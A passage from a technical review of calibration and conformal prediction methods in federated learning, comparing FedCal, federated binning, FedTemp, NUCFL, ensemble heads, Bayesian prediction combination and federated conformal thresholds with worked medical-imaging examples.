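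The results for negative log-likelihood are also less clear. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.86 for DoRA and 0.91 for FedPHA, a small difference given that DoRA was 9 points more accurate. For LoRA it was 1.43, worse than for all four prompt methods in the study. LoRA's Brier score of 0.50 is hard to reconcile with its ECE of 6.70% and accuracy of 84%, so one of the tables may contain an error.

Singha and colleagues explain the advantage of backbone methods by how far the federated weights end up from those of central training and how strongly the logits react to that distance. Prompt tuning changes the text representation of each class, so disagreement between clients can directly change the gaps between logits. Singha and colleagues prove that the product of the two factors limits how much the predictions can change. A lower limit for LoRA would make good calibration more plausible but would not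 guarantee it. In their supplement, they include curves in which LoRA has the smaller product, but they also write that the curves "must be replaced by measurements", so the curves are not yet evidence.

The choice of federated training method made little difference to CLIP's calibration. When CLIP was fine-tuned with LoRA, its ECE was 6.70% with FedAvg and between 6.79% and 7.03% with FedProx, FedDyn and FedNova.

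### How much rests on simulated clients

Chen, Peng, Chu, Singha and their colleagues all took their measurements on public image datasets that they divided among artificial clients, mostly with a Dirichlet split. Chu and colleagues describe using such a split even for FEMNIST, where each writer could have been a natural client. *Conformalized Neural Networks for Federated Uncertainty Quantification under Dual Heterogeneity* (2026) also uses a Dirichlet split, but only for the data that set the size of the prediction sets. Its training and test data have the same distribution at every client.

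*Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) argues that calibration errors in language models and other large pretrained models are likely to be uneven, because clients' texts differ in factual accuracy and subject matter. Training on a client's inaccurate texts could reinforce mistakes the model already makes with high confidence. These mistakes would be hard to detect from the server, since privacy rules limit its access to clients' outputs and it often has no test data from the same field. If the system uses the model's confidence as feedback for further personalisation, the mistakes could also affect later training.

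This problem differs from label skew because some clients have wrong labels or texts. A Dirichlet split also does not reproduce the differences between hospitals' scanners. With different scanners, images of the same disease may have different features at different hospitals, which would violate the assumption that the clients' updates differ only in the last layer. Correcting only that layer might then not be enough.

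## Correcting confidence without pooling the data

Some methods correct the probabilities of a finished model, and others change how the clients train or combine several models. They differ mainly in the labelled cases they need, because every correction requires comparing stated confidence with actual results somewhere.

### One fitted temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

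p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between the logits and lowers the confidence, and one below 1 does the opposite. In the ten-class example where the top logit is 4.51 above the others, T = 1.5 lowers the confidence from 0.91 to 0.69. The classes stay in the same order, so the predicted class does not change. Researchers choose the T with the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled cases that the model did not train on. They avoid the training cases because networks are usually more accurate on those than on new ones.

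These validation cases should represent the population on which the model must be calibrated. Peng et al. and Chu et al. consider temperature scaling impractical for federated models because the server would need a validation set drawn from all the clients' data, which privacy rules often forbid.

The clients could instead fit their own temperatures and let the server average them, but this can make calibration worse. In the example of the two hospitals, the model's confidence is always 0.80, but its accuracy is 95% at A and 65% at B. If the model has two classes, calibrating it requires T = 0.47 at A and T = 2.24 at B. The average, 1.36, lowers the confidence from 0.80 to 0.74. The model was already calibrated on the pool, so averaging introduces an error of 0.06.

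Peng and colleagues compared several corrections on four image datasets with four levels of label skew each. Averaged over the 16 settings, their figures come to:

| Correction | Average global ECE |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9.9% |
| Average of the clients' temperatures | 10.5% |
| Average of the clients' corrected probabilities | 7.0% |
| FedCal, Peng and colleagues' own method | 3.7% |
| One temperature fitted on a shared validation set | 2.3% |

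The temperature from the shared validation set did best, and Peng and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on performance. However, a federation can find that temperature without sharing any cases. Each client uses secure aggregation to send its total negative log-likelihood at each of 100 candidate temperatures, and the server picks the temperature with the lowest combined total. Only the clients need labelled cases that they kept out of training.

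A single temperature moves every confidence in the same direction, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident about some predictions and underconfident about others. It also can't correct local errors that cancel out when the data is pooled, such as those at hospitals A and B.

### FedCal's averaged scalers

FedCal replaces the single number with a small neural network, called a scaler, which takes the logits and returns corrected ones. It has two hidden layers of 64 units, or about 5,500 adjustable numbers for ten classes. Each round of training goes as follows:

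1. The server sends the selected clients the current classifier and the current global scaler.
2. Each client trains the classifier on its own data as in FedAvg.
3. It then fits its scaler to its own validation cases by minimising the negative log-likelihood.
4. The server averages the classifiers and, separately, the scalers.

The averaged scaler corrects the global model, and a client can keep its own scaler for local cases. Peng and colleagues found that local calibration errors on handwritten digits stayed low with every scaling method they tried, even under strong skew, so the difficult part is correcting the global model.

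Averaging scalers only works if their hidden units correspond. Two scalers can compute the same function with their units in different orders, and averaging them unit by unit can then cancel out what both have learned. FedCal reorders each client's units to match those of the global scaler, using only the weights. It also forces the scaler to preserve the original ranking of the classes. When Peng and colleagues removed this constraint in a test on handwritten digits, global ECE fell from 1.71% to 1.32%, but the share of cases with the true class among the top three also fell, from 92.3% to 87.9%.

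Peng and colleagues report that FedCal's global calibration error, averaged over 16 settings, was 47.66% lower than that of the best baseline that needs no shared validation set, which averages the clients' corrected probabilities. The datasets with the largest errors dominate this comparison, and CIFAR-100 alone accounts for almost three quarters of the difference. In four settings, all with mild or moderate skew, at least one baseline without shared data did slightly better than FedCal. The temperature fitted on shared data beat FedCal in 12 settings and tied in one.

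Other researchers found smaller benefits. FedCal reduced the average calibration error by 63% in Peng and colleagues' experiments, compared with no correction. Chu and colleagues tested it on four datasets, including three that Peng and colleagues had used, and their figures give an average reduction of only 9%. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.5, for example, ECE fell from 10.5% to 8.8%. Chu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they may have tuned FedCal less carefully. But there was also less for FedCal to correct, because their uncorrected models had calibration errors of 8% to 15% on CIFAR-100, compared with 20% to 32% for those of Peng and colleagues.

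Maddock and colleagues tested a version that trains the scaler only after the classifier is finished. It raised classwise ECE on four of seven datasets. A scaler with thousands of parameters can easily overfit a small client's validation cases, and training it for 12 rounds instead of throughout training may have made this worse.

### Counting outcomes in bins

Histogram binning takes corrected probabilities directly from observed frequencies. If 30% of the lesions with a stated melanoma probability between 0.40 and 0.41 turn out to be melanomas, the server changes that probability to 0.30. Cormode and Markov's federated version handles two classes. Maddock and colleagues extend it to many by treating each class as a separate yes/no question:

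1. For every class and every bin, each client counts how many of its held-out cases belong to the class and how many do not.
2. Secure aggregation adds up these counts over the clients taking part.
3. For each class, the server maps each bin to the share of its cases that belong to the class.
4. The corrected model looks up one value for each class and rescales the values to add up to one.

With ten classes and 128 bins, each client sends 2,560 counts. Adding these counts across clients gives exact totals, however skewed each client's data is, so once every client has contributed, the correction is the same as one fitted on pooled data.

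The difficulty comes earlier, when only some clients have contributed. Maddock and colleagues sampled 10 of 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10. After a few rounds, naive binning reflected the class frequencies of the clients sampled so far, and the corrected model became less accurate on the global test data. For example, suppose the first clients have many moles but only 20 of the federation's 1,000 melanomas. In the bin at 0.70, they have 2 melanomas and 8 moles. Naive binning then lowers the melanoma probability from 0.70 to 0.20, and the prediction changes to "mole".

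Maddock and colleagues repair this by letting the server mix the binned value g_j for class j with the model's original probability p_j:

new p_j = α_j · g_j + (1 − α_j) · p_j

The weight α_j is the number of examples of class j counted so far divided by the number in the whole federation, capped at 1. In the example it is 0.02, so the melanoma probability becomes 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69, and the prediction stays the same. As more clients report, α_j grows, which gradually shifts the weight to the observed frequencies.

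However, the weight does not depend on how many cases from other classes the server has counted. If a cancer centre with most of the federation's melanomas reports first, α_j is already close to 1 for melanoma while most of the moles have not been counted. The corrected melanoma probabilities are then too high.

The full method, FedBBQ, also removes the need to choose one number of bins. The server merges neighbouring bins to form seven histograms, with 2 to 128 bins, and averages their corrections, giving more weight to the histograms that fit the data better.

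Maddock and colleagues also fitted temperatures by federated averaging over several rounds, a method they call FedTemp. It did much better than Peng and colleagues' average of separately fitted temperatures, perhaps because clients in later rounds start from a shared value. Vector and matrix scaling, which are more flexible, did worse. They add an adjustable constant to each class's logit, which lets a client shift predictions towards classes that are common in its own data, and accuracy on the global test data fell.

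The table shows classwise ECE after 12 rounds, with strong label skew on the artificially divided datasets. The Shakespeare task is to predict the next character in play texts. The last two columns give results under user-level differential privacy, which hides everything one client holds.

| Dataset | No correction | Weighted FedBBQ | FedTemp | Weighted FedBBQ, private (ε = 1) | FedTemp, private (ε = 1) |
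| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.11% | 2.50% | 2.43% | 3.09% | 4.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.94% | 0.29% | 0.34% | 0.13%, less accurate | 0.35% |
| SVHN | 2.05% | 1.48% | 2.17% | 2.05% | 2.01% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.21% | 0.19% | 0.20% | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| FEMNIST | 0.18% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| MNIST | 0.77% | 0.59% | 0.76% | 0.77% | 0.75% |
| Shakespeare | 0.14% | 0.20% | 0.17% | 0.15% | 0.14% |

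Without privacy noise, weighted binning had lower error than FedTemp on five of the seven datasets. On CIFAR-10, FedTemp was better after a few rounds, but binning overtook it at about 30 rounds, the number Maddock and colleagues recommend. On Shakespeare, the model had the lowest error with neither correction.

These figures are for the pooled test sets, so under label skew a hospital would still have to adjust the corrected probabilities to its own class frequencies.

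### Why privacy noise favours temperature scaling

Under user-level privacy, clipping can distort the frequencies that binning relies on. The privacy loss from binning also grows with the number of histograms multiplied by the number of rounds. Ten classes require 20 histograms, and a hundred require 200. FedTemp sends only one number per round. FedCal's scaler requires sending many more, and under strict privacy it made calibration worse on all seven datasets.

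Maddock and colleagues therefore recommend FedTemp when the correction has to be private. The table supports this mostly because FedTemp does no harm. It reduced the error substantially on the two CIFAR datasets and left calibration almost unchanged on the other five. Weighted binning had a clearly lower error on CIFAR-10 even with privacy noise. On several other datasets it performed almost the same as the uncorrected model, probably because clipping shrinks the counts so much that α_j stays close to zero and the server hardly applies the correction.

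FedTemp's error on SVHN was even slightly lower with privacy noise (2.01%) than without it (2.17%). Maddock and colleagues attribute such gains to clipping, which limits the influence of clients whose skewed data lead to extreme temperatures.

The privacy guarantee in these experiments covers only the correction, because Maddock and colleagues trained the underlying classifiers without differential privacy. A classifier trained privately would probably need more correction. According to Maddock and colleagues, *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that both the clipping and the noise in private training increase calibration error. That paper studied central training, in which the system clips each example's gradient.

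A simple calculation shows how clipping can lead to overconfidence. Suppose a model states the same confidence c for every case and is right 80% of the time. In training, each correct case pushes the confidence up with force 1 − c and each wrong case pushes it down with force c. Training settles where the two balance:

0.8 × (1 − c) = 0.2 × c, so c = 0.80

If clipping limits each push to 0.2, the wrong cases lose most of their influence, and the balance becomes

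0.8 × (1 − c) = 0.2 × 0.2, so c = 0.95

The model is still right 80% of the time, but its confidence is now 0.95. User-level privacy clips a client's whole update instead of each example's gradient, so the effect may differ in a federation. Bu and colleagues reduced the calibration error by adding a temperature after training, which they also fitted privately.

### A calibration penalty during training

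Held-out cases are scarce at small clients, so Chu and colleagues correct confidence during training instead. Their method, NUCFL (short for non-uniform calibration for federated learning), has each client m minimise

classification loss + λ_m · | average accuracy − average confidence |

The second term is a penalty called DCA, which comes from earlier work on central training. A variant called MDCA computes the difference separately for each class.

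Chu and colleagues' own contribution is the weight λ_m. Each client sets λ_m to the similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the change in its own model so far this round and the change in the global model in the previous round. The idea is that a client whose model moves in the same direction as the global model probably has representative data, so improving its calibration should help the global model. A client whose model moves in a different direction gets a small calibration penalty and trains mainly for accuracy.

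These are ECE results on CIFAR-100 with 50 clients and α = 0.5:

| Training method | No penalty | Same DCA weight for all clients | NUCFL with DCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 10.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| FedProx | 9.4% | 8.7% | 8.0% |
| Scaffold | 11.4% | 9.3% | 8.4% |
| FedDyn | 12.5% | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| FedNova | 11.5% | 9.3% | 8.5% |

Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every row. About two thirds of the overall improvement came from the ordinary penalty and the rest from the similarity weights. On FEMNIST with FedAvg, the ordinary penalty lowered ECE from 4.17% to 3.61%, and the similarity weights lowered it only slightly further, to 3.52%. The weights also added little when 10 of 100 clients took part in each round of training on CIFAR-100, where ECE was 11.5% without a penalty, 9.3% with the ordinary one and 9.1% with NUCFL.

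Even these gains may not be due to similarity. Chu and colleagues tried weights of 1, 5 and 10 for the ordinary penalty, whereas NUCFL's weights can't exceed 1. A smaller weight shared by all clients might have worked equally well.

To check their reasoning, Chu and colleagues reversed the rule by using one divided by the similarity as the weight. ECE rose to 13.9%, worse than with no penalty. However, this change also makes the penalty much larger, since a client with a similarity of 0.1 gets a weight of 10 instead of 0.1. Using one minus the similarity would have reversed the order of the clients while keeping the weights between 0 and 1.

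A more basic weakness is that the penalty compares confidence with accuracy on the client's training data. A network that has memorised its training images classifies them all correctly, so it can assign them a confidence of 1 without penalty, however often it errs on new images. A correction after training can therefore still help. When Chu and colleagues collected five images from each client and fitted a temperature to them, ECE with NUCFL fell from 6.1% to 5.9%. Temperature scaling without NUCFL gave 8.2%.

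### Many heads at each client

Chen and colleagues correct confidence separately at each client. Retraining a model's classification head on a client's own data reduces F-ECE, but it still leaves the client with a single set of weights. Their method, Assembled Projection Heads (APH), trains many heads and averages them:

1. The client takes the finished federated model and freezes the layers that compute features.
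2. It makes several copies of the head and adds random noise to the weights of each.
3. It retrains every copy on its own labelled data, with a different randomly chosen learning rate for each.
4. For a new case it computes the features once, passes them through all the heads and averages the predictions.

Averaging lowers confidence where the heads disagree. It adds little computation, because most of the computation is in the shared layers. With a 50-layer ResNet, 10 heads added 2.4% to the computation for a prediction and 100 heads added 24.5%. Going from 10 heads to 100 lowered F-ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.091 to 0.071.

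The main comparison used ten clients with skewed labels:

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 F-ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 F-ECE | Tiny ImageNet accuracy | Tiny ImageNet F-ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 61.5% | 0.168 | 28.4% | 0.458 | 9.8% | 0.395 |
| Average of the clients' models' predictions | 60.1% | 0.130 | 28.6% | 0.395 | 12.7% | 0.081 |
| FedAvg with one retrained head | 78.4% | 0.073 | 32.3% | 0.426 | 23.9% | 0.275 |
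| FedAvg with APH | 90.2% | 0.036 | 48.4% | 0.091 | 29.4% | 0.089 |

F-ECE on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.168 to 0.036, but accuracy also rose from 61.5% to 90.2%, which better calibration alone cannot explain. The APH heads, like a single retrained head, adapt to each client's class frequencies, which makes the task easier when a client has only a few common classes. Higher accuracy also leaves less room for overconfidence. Retraining a single head was enough to produce 72% of the fall in F-ECE.

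The comparison between one head and many also does not isolate the effect of averaging. Averaging predictions rarely raises accuracy by 12 points, so the APH heads probably also benefited from more effective learning rates, whose upper limit Chen and colleagues tuned.

Better evidence for averaging comes from models personalised before APH was applied. With FedALA on CIFAR-100, accuracy barely changed, from 41.6% to 42.7%, while F-ECE fell from 0.396 to 0.090. On CIFAR-10, where FedALA was already fairly well calibrated, F-ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.047.

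APH did not give the best result in every comparison. On Tiny ImageNet, averaging the clients' models gave a slightly lower F-ECE than APH (0.081 compared with 0.089) but much lower accuracy. Adding APH to FedFOMO, another personalised method, lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 30.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 21.5% to 21.0% on Tiny ImageNet.

For FedDyn on Tiny ImageNet, APH reduced F-ECE from 0.602 to 0.073, but negative log-likelihood rose from 10.5 to 13.8. Assigning equal probability to all 200 classes would give 5.3, so the model must often have given the true class an extremely small probability. The low F-ECE doesn't reveal this because it shows only that confidence in the predicted classes was close to accuracy on average.

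APH also needs enough labelled cases at each client to train the heads, so a new hospital cannot benefit until it has them. The heads are fitted to a mix of patients that may change.

### Multiplying or averaging predictions

Bayesian methods try to produce good confidence from the start. Limited data leave many settings of a network's weights plausible, and a Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over them, called the posterior. It predicts by averaging the outputs of networks drawn from this distribution. Where the data do not determine the answer, the networks should disagree, which should lower the averaged confidence.

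In a federation, each client can compute a posterior from its own data, and the server must combine these posteriors. Hasan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated One Round Federated Learning with Bayesian Inference in the Predictive Space*, explain that FedAvg does this crudely, finding the centre of the combined posterior if every client's posterior is a normal distribution with the same fixed spread in all directions. An earlier method, embarrassingly parallel MCMC, estimates each client's posterior and multiplies the estimates, but with normal distributions the computation grows with the cube of the number of weights. Federated posterior averaging needs much less computation but takes several rounds. Both methods work badly for neural networks if they rely on normal distributions, because the real posteriors have many separate peaks.

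It is simpler to combine the clients' predictions for each case. The Bayesian committee machine, proposed in 2000, multiplies them:

p(y | x) ∝ Π_i p_i(y | x) / p_0(y | x)^(n−1)

Here p_i is client i's prediction, n is the number of clients and p_0 is the prediction before seeing any data. The division ensures that p_0 counts only once. The alternative, a mixture, averages the clients' predictions, weighted by how much data each client has.

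Suppose two equally large clients each give a lesion a melanoma probability of 0.80, and p_0 is 0.50. The average is 0.80. The product is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94

Multiplying is right if the clients contribute independent evidence. For example, one client may have learned to judge a lesion only by its colour and the other only by its outline. If colour and outline vary independently among melanomas and among moles, each multiplies the odds by 4, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Averaging is right if both clients have learned the same thing from similar patients. The second prediction of 0.80 then only repeats the first, so multiplying would count the same evidence twice. With five such clients, multiplying would give a probability of 0.999.

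Hasan and colleagues prove general versions of this for two idealised federations. In the homogeneous one, all clients' data come from the same distribution, and every client has learned the correct probability. In the heterogeneous one, the clients' inputs lie in completely separate regions, so only one client knows about a given case and the others return p_0. If the correct probability is 0.80, two clients give these results:

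| | Homogeneous | Heterogeneous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clients' predictions | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.50 |
| Product | 0.94, overconfident | 0.80, correct |
| Average | 0.80, correct | 0.65, underconfident |

Real federations are somewhere in between, so Hasan and colleagues' method, β-Predictive Bayes, interpolates between the two:

log p_β = β · log(product) + (1 − β) · log(average)

The probabilities then have to be rescaled to add up to one. With β = 0 the result is the average and with β = 1 the product. With β = 0.5, the two cases in the table give 0.89 and 0.73. The whole procedure takes one round of communication:

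1. Each client draws several networks from its posterior and sends them to the server.
2. The server computes each client's prediction by averaging over that client's networks.
3. It chooses the β with the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled data of its own.
4. It trains a single network to imitate the combined predictions, a step called distillation, and sends this network to the clients.

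Hasan and colleagues tested the method with five clients on five image datasets. It had the lowest negative log-likelihood and generally the lowest ECE, with the plain average next. They also tested it on regression tasks, where a model predicts a number and its uncertainty. For these they sorted the data by a feature such as the date before dividing it, to make the clients differ. The table gives the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better:

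| Dataset | Average | Product | β-Predictive Bayes | Distilled network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air quality | 9.45 | 10.17 | 7.05 | 4.53 |
| Bike rental | 1.22 | 1.47 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Wine quality | 2.57 | 3.06 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Real estate | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Forest fires | 1.39 | 2.57 | 1.55 | 1.56 |

Interpolating between the product and the average beat both on four of the five datasets. But the theory favours the product when clients differ, and the product did worse than the average every time. Sorting may not have separated the clients' inputs as completely as the theorem requires, or the local models may have been too confident outside their own data. On four datasets, the distilled network was also much better than the predictions it was trained to match. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the smaller model had a regularising effect, so these gains do not all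 come from choosing β well. Without distillation, another Bayesian ensemble method, FedBE, did better than β-Predictive Bayes on four of the five datasets.

Label skew is a problem for the product. The theorems assume that a client returns p_0 for cases its training data doesn't cover, and Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that softmax networks may not do so. A model trained at a practice that has never recorded a melanoma is likely to classify every lesion as a mole. If it gives melanoma a probability of 0.01 and the cancer centre's model gives 0.80, the normalised product is 0.04, which is much closer to the prediction of the client with no melanoma data. The average is 0.41, which is also too low if the cancer centre is right.

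β-Predictive Bayes also needs data on the server, labelled for choosing β and at least unlabelled for distillation. Hasan and colleagues set aside 20% of the original training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 10,000 images. Few federations of hospitals could collect a comparable set, and one that did could also fit an ordinary temperature on it.

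## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

A classifier can also express uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers. A doctor might see "melanoma or mole" instead of "melanoma, 0.91". Coverage is the share of the classifier's sets that contain the correct answer, for example 90%. Conformal prediction can reach a chosen coverage with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one.

### How 99 cases set the threshold

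The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled cases that the model did not train on, known as calibration cases. Each case gets a score that is higher the worse the model did on it. A standard choice, used by Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, is one minus the model's probability for the true class. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the procedure is:

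1. Compute the score of every calibration case. If the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.70, the score is 0.30.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new case, compute the score that each class would have if it were the true one. The set consists of all classes with scores no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with probabilities of 0.60 for melanoma, 0.30 for mole and 0.10 for keratosis gets the set "melanoma or mole", and one with a probability of 0.97 for mole gets only "mole".

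The set misses the true class only if the new case's true-class score is above the threshold. If the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 calibration scores, it is among the lowest 90 with probability 0.90. For n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Coverage is then at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) (*FedCF*, 2025). The upper limit requires that no two scores are equal.

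This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new case among the calibration cases would not change the probability of any outcome. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that exchangeable cases must have the same distribution but need not be independent. The argument assumes nothing about the quality of the model.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. Any particular set of 99 calibration cases gives a fixed threshold, whose long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With nine calibration cases, the typical difference is about 9 points.

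### Coverage is not calibration

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) treats prediction sets and calibrated probabilities as two separate ways to quantify uncertainty. Calibration requires the stated probability to match the observed frequency at every confidence level, whereas coverage is a single frequency over all cases. Doubling the logits of a two-class model raises a confidence of 0.80 to 0.94 and can ruin its calibration. But the scores keep their order, so recomputing the threshold gives exactly the same prediction sets as before.

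A set that always contains every class has 100% coverage but is useless, so researchers also report the average size of the sets, which should be small. A poor model can still reach the target coverage, but its sets will be larger.

Overall coverage of 90% can also hide poor coverage of the most important cases. At the village practice, where one lesion in ten is a melanoma, sets that contain the true answer for 95% of moles and 45% of melanomas have 90% coverage overall. In *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody can generally guarantee coverage for each input without strong assumptions. In their experiments, the score based on one minus the probability gave too much coverage when the sets were small and too little when they were large. *Federated Conditional Conformal Prediction via Generative Models*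 (2025) proposes sets that adapt to each input, but its guarantee is only approximate.

Coverage is easy to measure. Each client counts how many of the prediction sets for its test examples contain the true answer. Unlike expected calibration error, coverage doesn't require grouping predictions into confidence bins.

### One threshold for the whole federation

If all clients' data had the same distribution, any client could compute a threshold for everyone. To test what happens when the distributions differ, Lu and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 among 20 clients with five classes each and computed the threshold from one client's data. This threshold gave the intended coverage on that client's test cases but too little on all clients' combined test cases.

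Their method, federated conformal prediction (FCP), computes one threshold from all the clients' scores. With N calibration cases at K clients, it takes the score with rank (1 − α)(N + K), rounded up. For ten hospitals with 99 cases each and a target of 90%, that is the 900th smallest of 990 scores. (The published theorem has "largest" instead of "smallest", but the 900th largest score would cover only about 9% of cases.)

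The assumption is weaker than full exchangeability. A new case comes from one of the hospitals and is exchangeable with that hospital's calibration cases, but the hospitals can differ from one another in any way. Each hospital's list of scores therefore needs its own extra place for the new case, which is why the formula has N + K and not N + 1. Lu and colleagues prove that

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + K / (N + K)

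In the example, coverage is between 90% and 91%. The required rank exists only if the clients have enough cases, an average of at least 9 per client for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target.

This guarantee applies to a case drawn from the whole federation, with each client weighted by its number of calibration cases plus one. It does not apply to each client separately. If two equally large hospitals have coverage of 99% and 81%, the average is 90% and the guarantee holds, but patients at the second are 19 times as likely to get a set that omits the correct diagnosis.

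Heterogeneity also makes the prediction sets larger because it makes the model worse. Lu and colleagues compared the average set sizes of federated models and a centrally trained model at 90% target coverage. The training method TCT starts with FedAvg, then optimises a simpler, convex approximation of the network.

| Dataset | How the clients differ | FedAvg | TCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | one class each | 8.6 times | 1.1 times |
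| CIFAR-10 | two classes each | 3.5 times | 1.2 times |
| CIFAR-100 | five classes each | 3.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions) | disease category | 2.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Fitzpatrick17k | skin type | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |

FashionMNIST has only ten classes, and Lu and colleagues made every prediction set contain at least one. The FedAvg sets for FashionMNIST must therefore have averaged at least 8.6 classes, so a user would learn almost nothing from them.

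Set size can still help a doctor decide which cases to review. On Fitzpatrick17k, which has 114 skin conditions, the TCT model had about 53% accuracy. Accuracy on the remaining cases rose to 77% when Lu and colleagues removed the 50% with the largest sets, and to 95% when they removed 80%. They note that this use of set size has no coverage guarantee.

### Reweighting the scores for one client

Under label skew, a federation can do better for a particular client. Suppose melanomas make up 50% of cases at the cancer centre and 10% at the village practice. If both have equally many calibration cases, 30% of the pooled cases are melanomas. The pooled threshold covers 76% of melanomas and 96% of moles, or 90% of cases overall. Each class looks the same at both clients, so these percentages hold at each. Coverage is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 96% = 86% at the cancer centre and 0.1 × 76% + 0.9 × 96% = 94%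 at the practice.

Plassier, Makni and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift*, correct this by giving every calibration case of class y the weight

w_y = (frequency of y at the chosen client) / (frequency of y in the pool)

For the cancer centre, each melanoma counts as 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 cases and each mole as 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. The weighted pool then has the cancer centre's mix of classes, and the server raises the threshold until it covers 90% of the weighted cases. For the practice, each melanoma counts as 0.33 cases and each mole as 1.29, and the threshold falls. Each client gets roughly its target coverage while using all clients' calibration cases.

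In practice, the class frequencies are estimated from the clients' training labels. Plassier and colleagues prove that errors in these estimates carry over to coverage. With two classes and accurately known pooled frequencies, the coverage error is at most about as large as the error in the client's estimated prevalence. For a village practice with 100 training examples, this limit is typically 3 percentage points. Plassier and colleagues recommend estimating the frequencies for groups of similar clients when individual clients have little data.

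Their algorithm, DP-FedCP, finds the threshold in the same way as federated averaging finds a model. For a 90% target, a threshold q incurs a loss of 0.9 for every unit by which a score exceeds it and 0.1 for every unit by which a score falls short of it. The total loss is lowest when 90% of the weighted scores are below q. The clients move q in small steps that reduce this loss on their own scores, adding random noise for differential privacy, and the server averages the results. The clients also add noise to the class counts that they send. (One line of the published pseudo-code makes clients send the scores themselves, which would undo much of this protection.)

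Like the shared likelihood ratio described earlier, these weights don't correct for differences between the hospitals' cameras.

### Averaging the clients' thresholds

The server generally can't find the threshold of the pooled scores by averaging thresholds that the clients compute themselves, although that would be simpler. For example, if two equally large clients have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, their own 90% thresholds are 0.9 and 2.7, which average 1.8, while the 90% threshold of the pooled scores is 2.4. (Scores such as −ln p can exceed 1.)

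| Threshold | Coverage at the first client | Coverage at the second | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 (average of thresholds) | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| 2.4 (pooled scores) | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Lu and colleagues found that simple averaging did not give the correct coverage on Fitzpatrick17k. They instead have each client send a T-Digest, a compact summary of its scores that the server can merge with the others. The resulting threshold was close to the exact one computed from the pooled scores. *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues, 2023) also needs only one round of communication. Each client sends one quantile of its scores, and the server takes a quantile of those.

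FedWQ-CP, the method in *Conformalized Neural Networks for Federated Uncertainty Quantification under Dual Heterogeneity*, averages the clients' thresholds, weighting each by the client's number of calibration cases. The paper describes this as a heuristic without a finite-sample guarantee. Weighting does not help in the example above, where both clients are the same size.

The experiments used six simulated clients and a coverage target of 95%. Three clients had small convolutional networks trained for five passes over the data, and three had much weaker linear models trained for one pass. The table gives average coverage and set size across all six clients.

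| Dataset | FedWQ-CP coverage | FedWQ-CP set size | FCP coverage | FCP set size | DP-FedCP coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (10 classes) | 99.8% | 3.00 | 100.0% | 7.28 | 39.6% |
| FashionMNIST (10) | 99.4% | 3.49 | 100.0% | 5.60 | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 96.2% | 5.82 | 97.5% | 6.46 | 83.0% |
| DermaMNIST (7) | 96.8% | 3.52 | 98.4% | 4.18 | 81.1% |
| BloodMNIST (8) | 98.2% | 3.11 | 99.8% | 4.96 | 68.0% |
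| TissueMNIST (8) | 95.0% | 4.84 | 96.3% | 5.21 | 89.5% |

FedWQ-CP gave smaller sets than FCP on every dataset. Its coverage was also lower, which was an advantage here because FCP overshot the target. Coverage was similar across clients, ranging from 95.8% to 96.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.1% to 95.9% on TissueMNIST, where all three stronger models were slightly below the target. The sets were still large, with almost six of the ten classes on CIFAR-10. On a seventh dataset, where the models predicted one of five grades of eye disease as a number, the average interval was 4.63 wide, which is wider than the whole scale if the grades run from 0 to 4.

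The very low coverage of DP-FedCP is probably weak evidence about reweighting, because DP-FedCP assumes one shared model and here every client had its own. The score may also have lowered coverage. It adds up the probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one, so when a network is almost certain of a digit, the score is close to 1 even if the network is right. A threshold of 0.99 would then leave most sets empty. This would explain why DP-FedCP covered only 6% to 7% of the digits with the stronger models but about 72% with the less confident linear ones. Plassier and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by adding a random element to the score.

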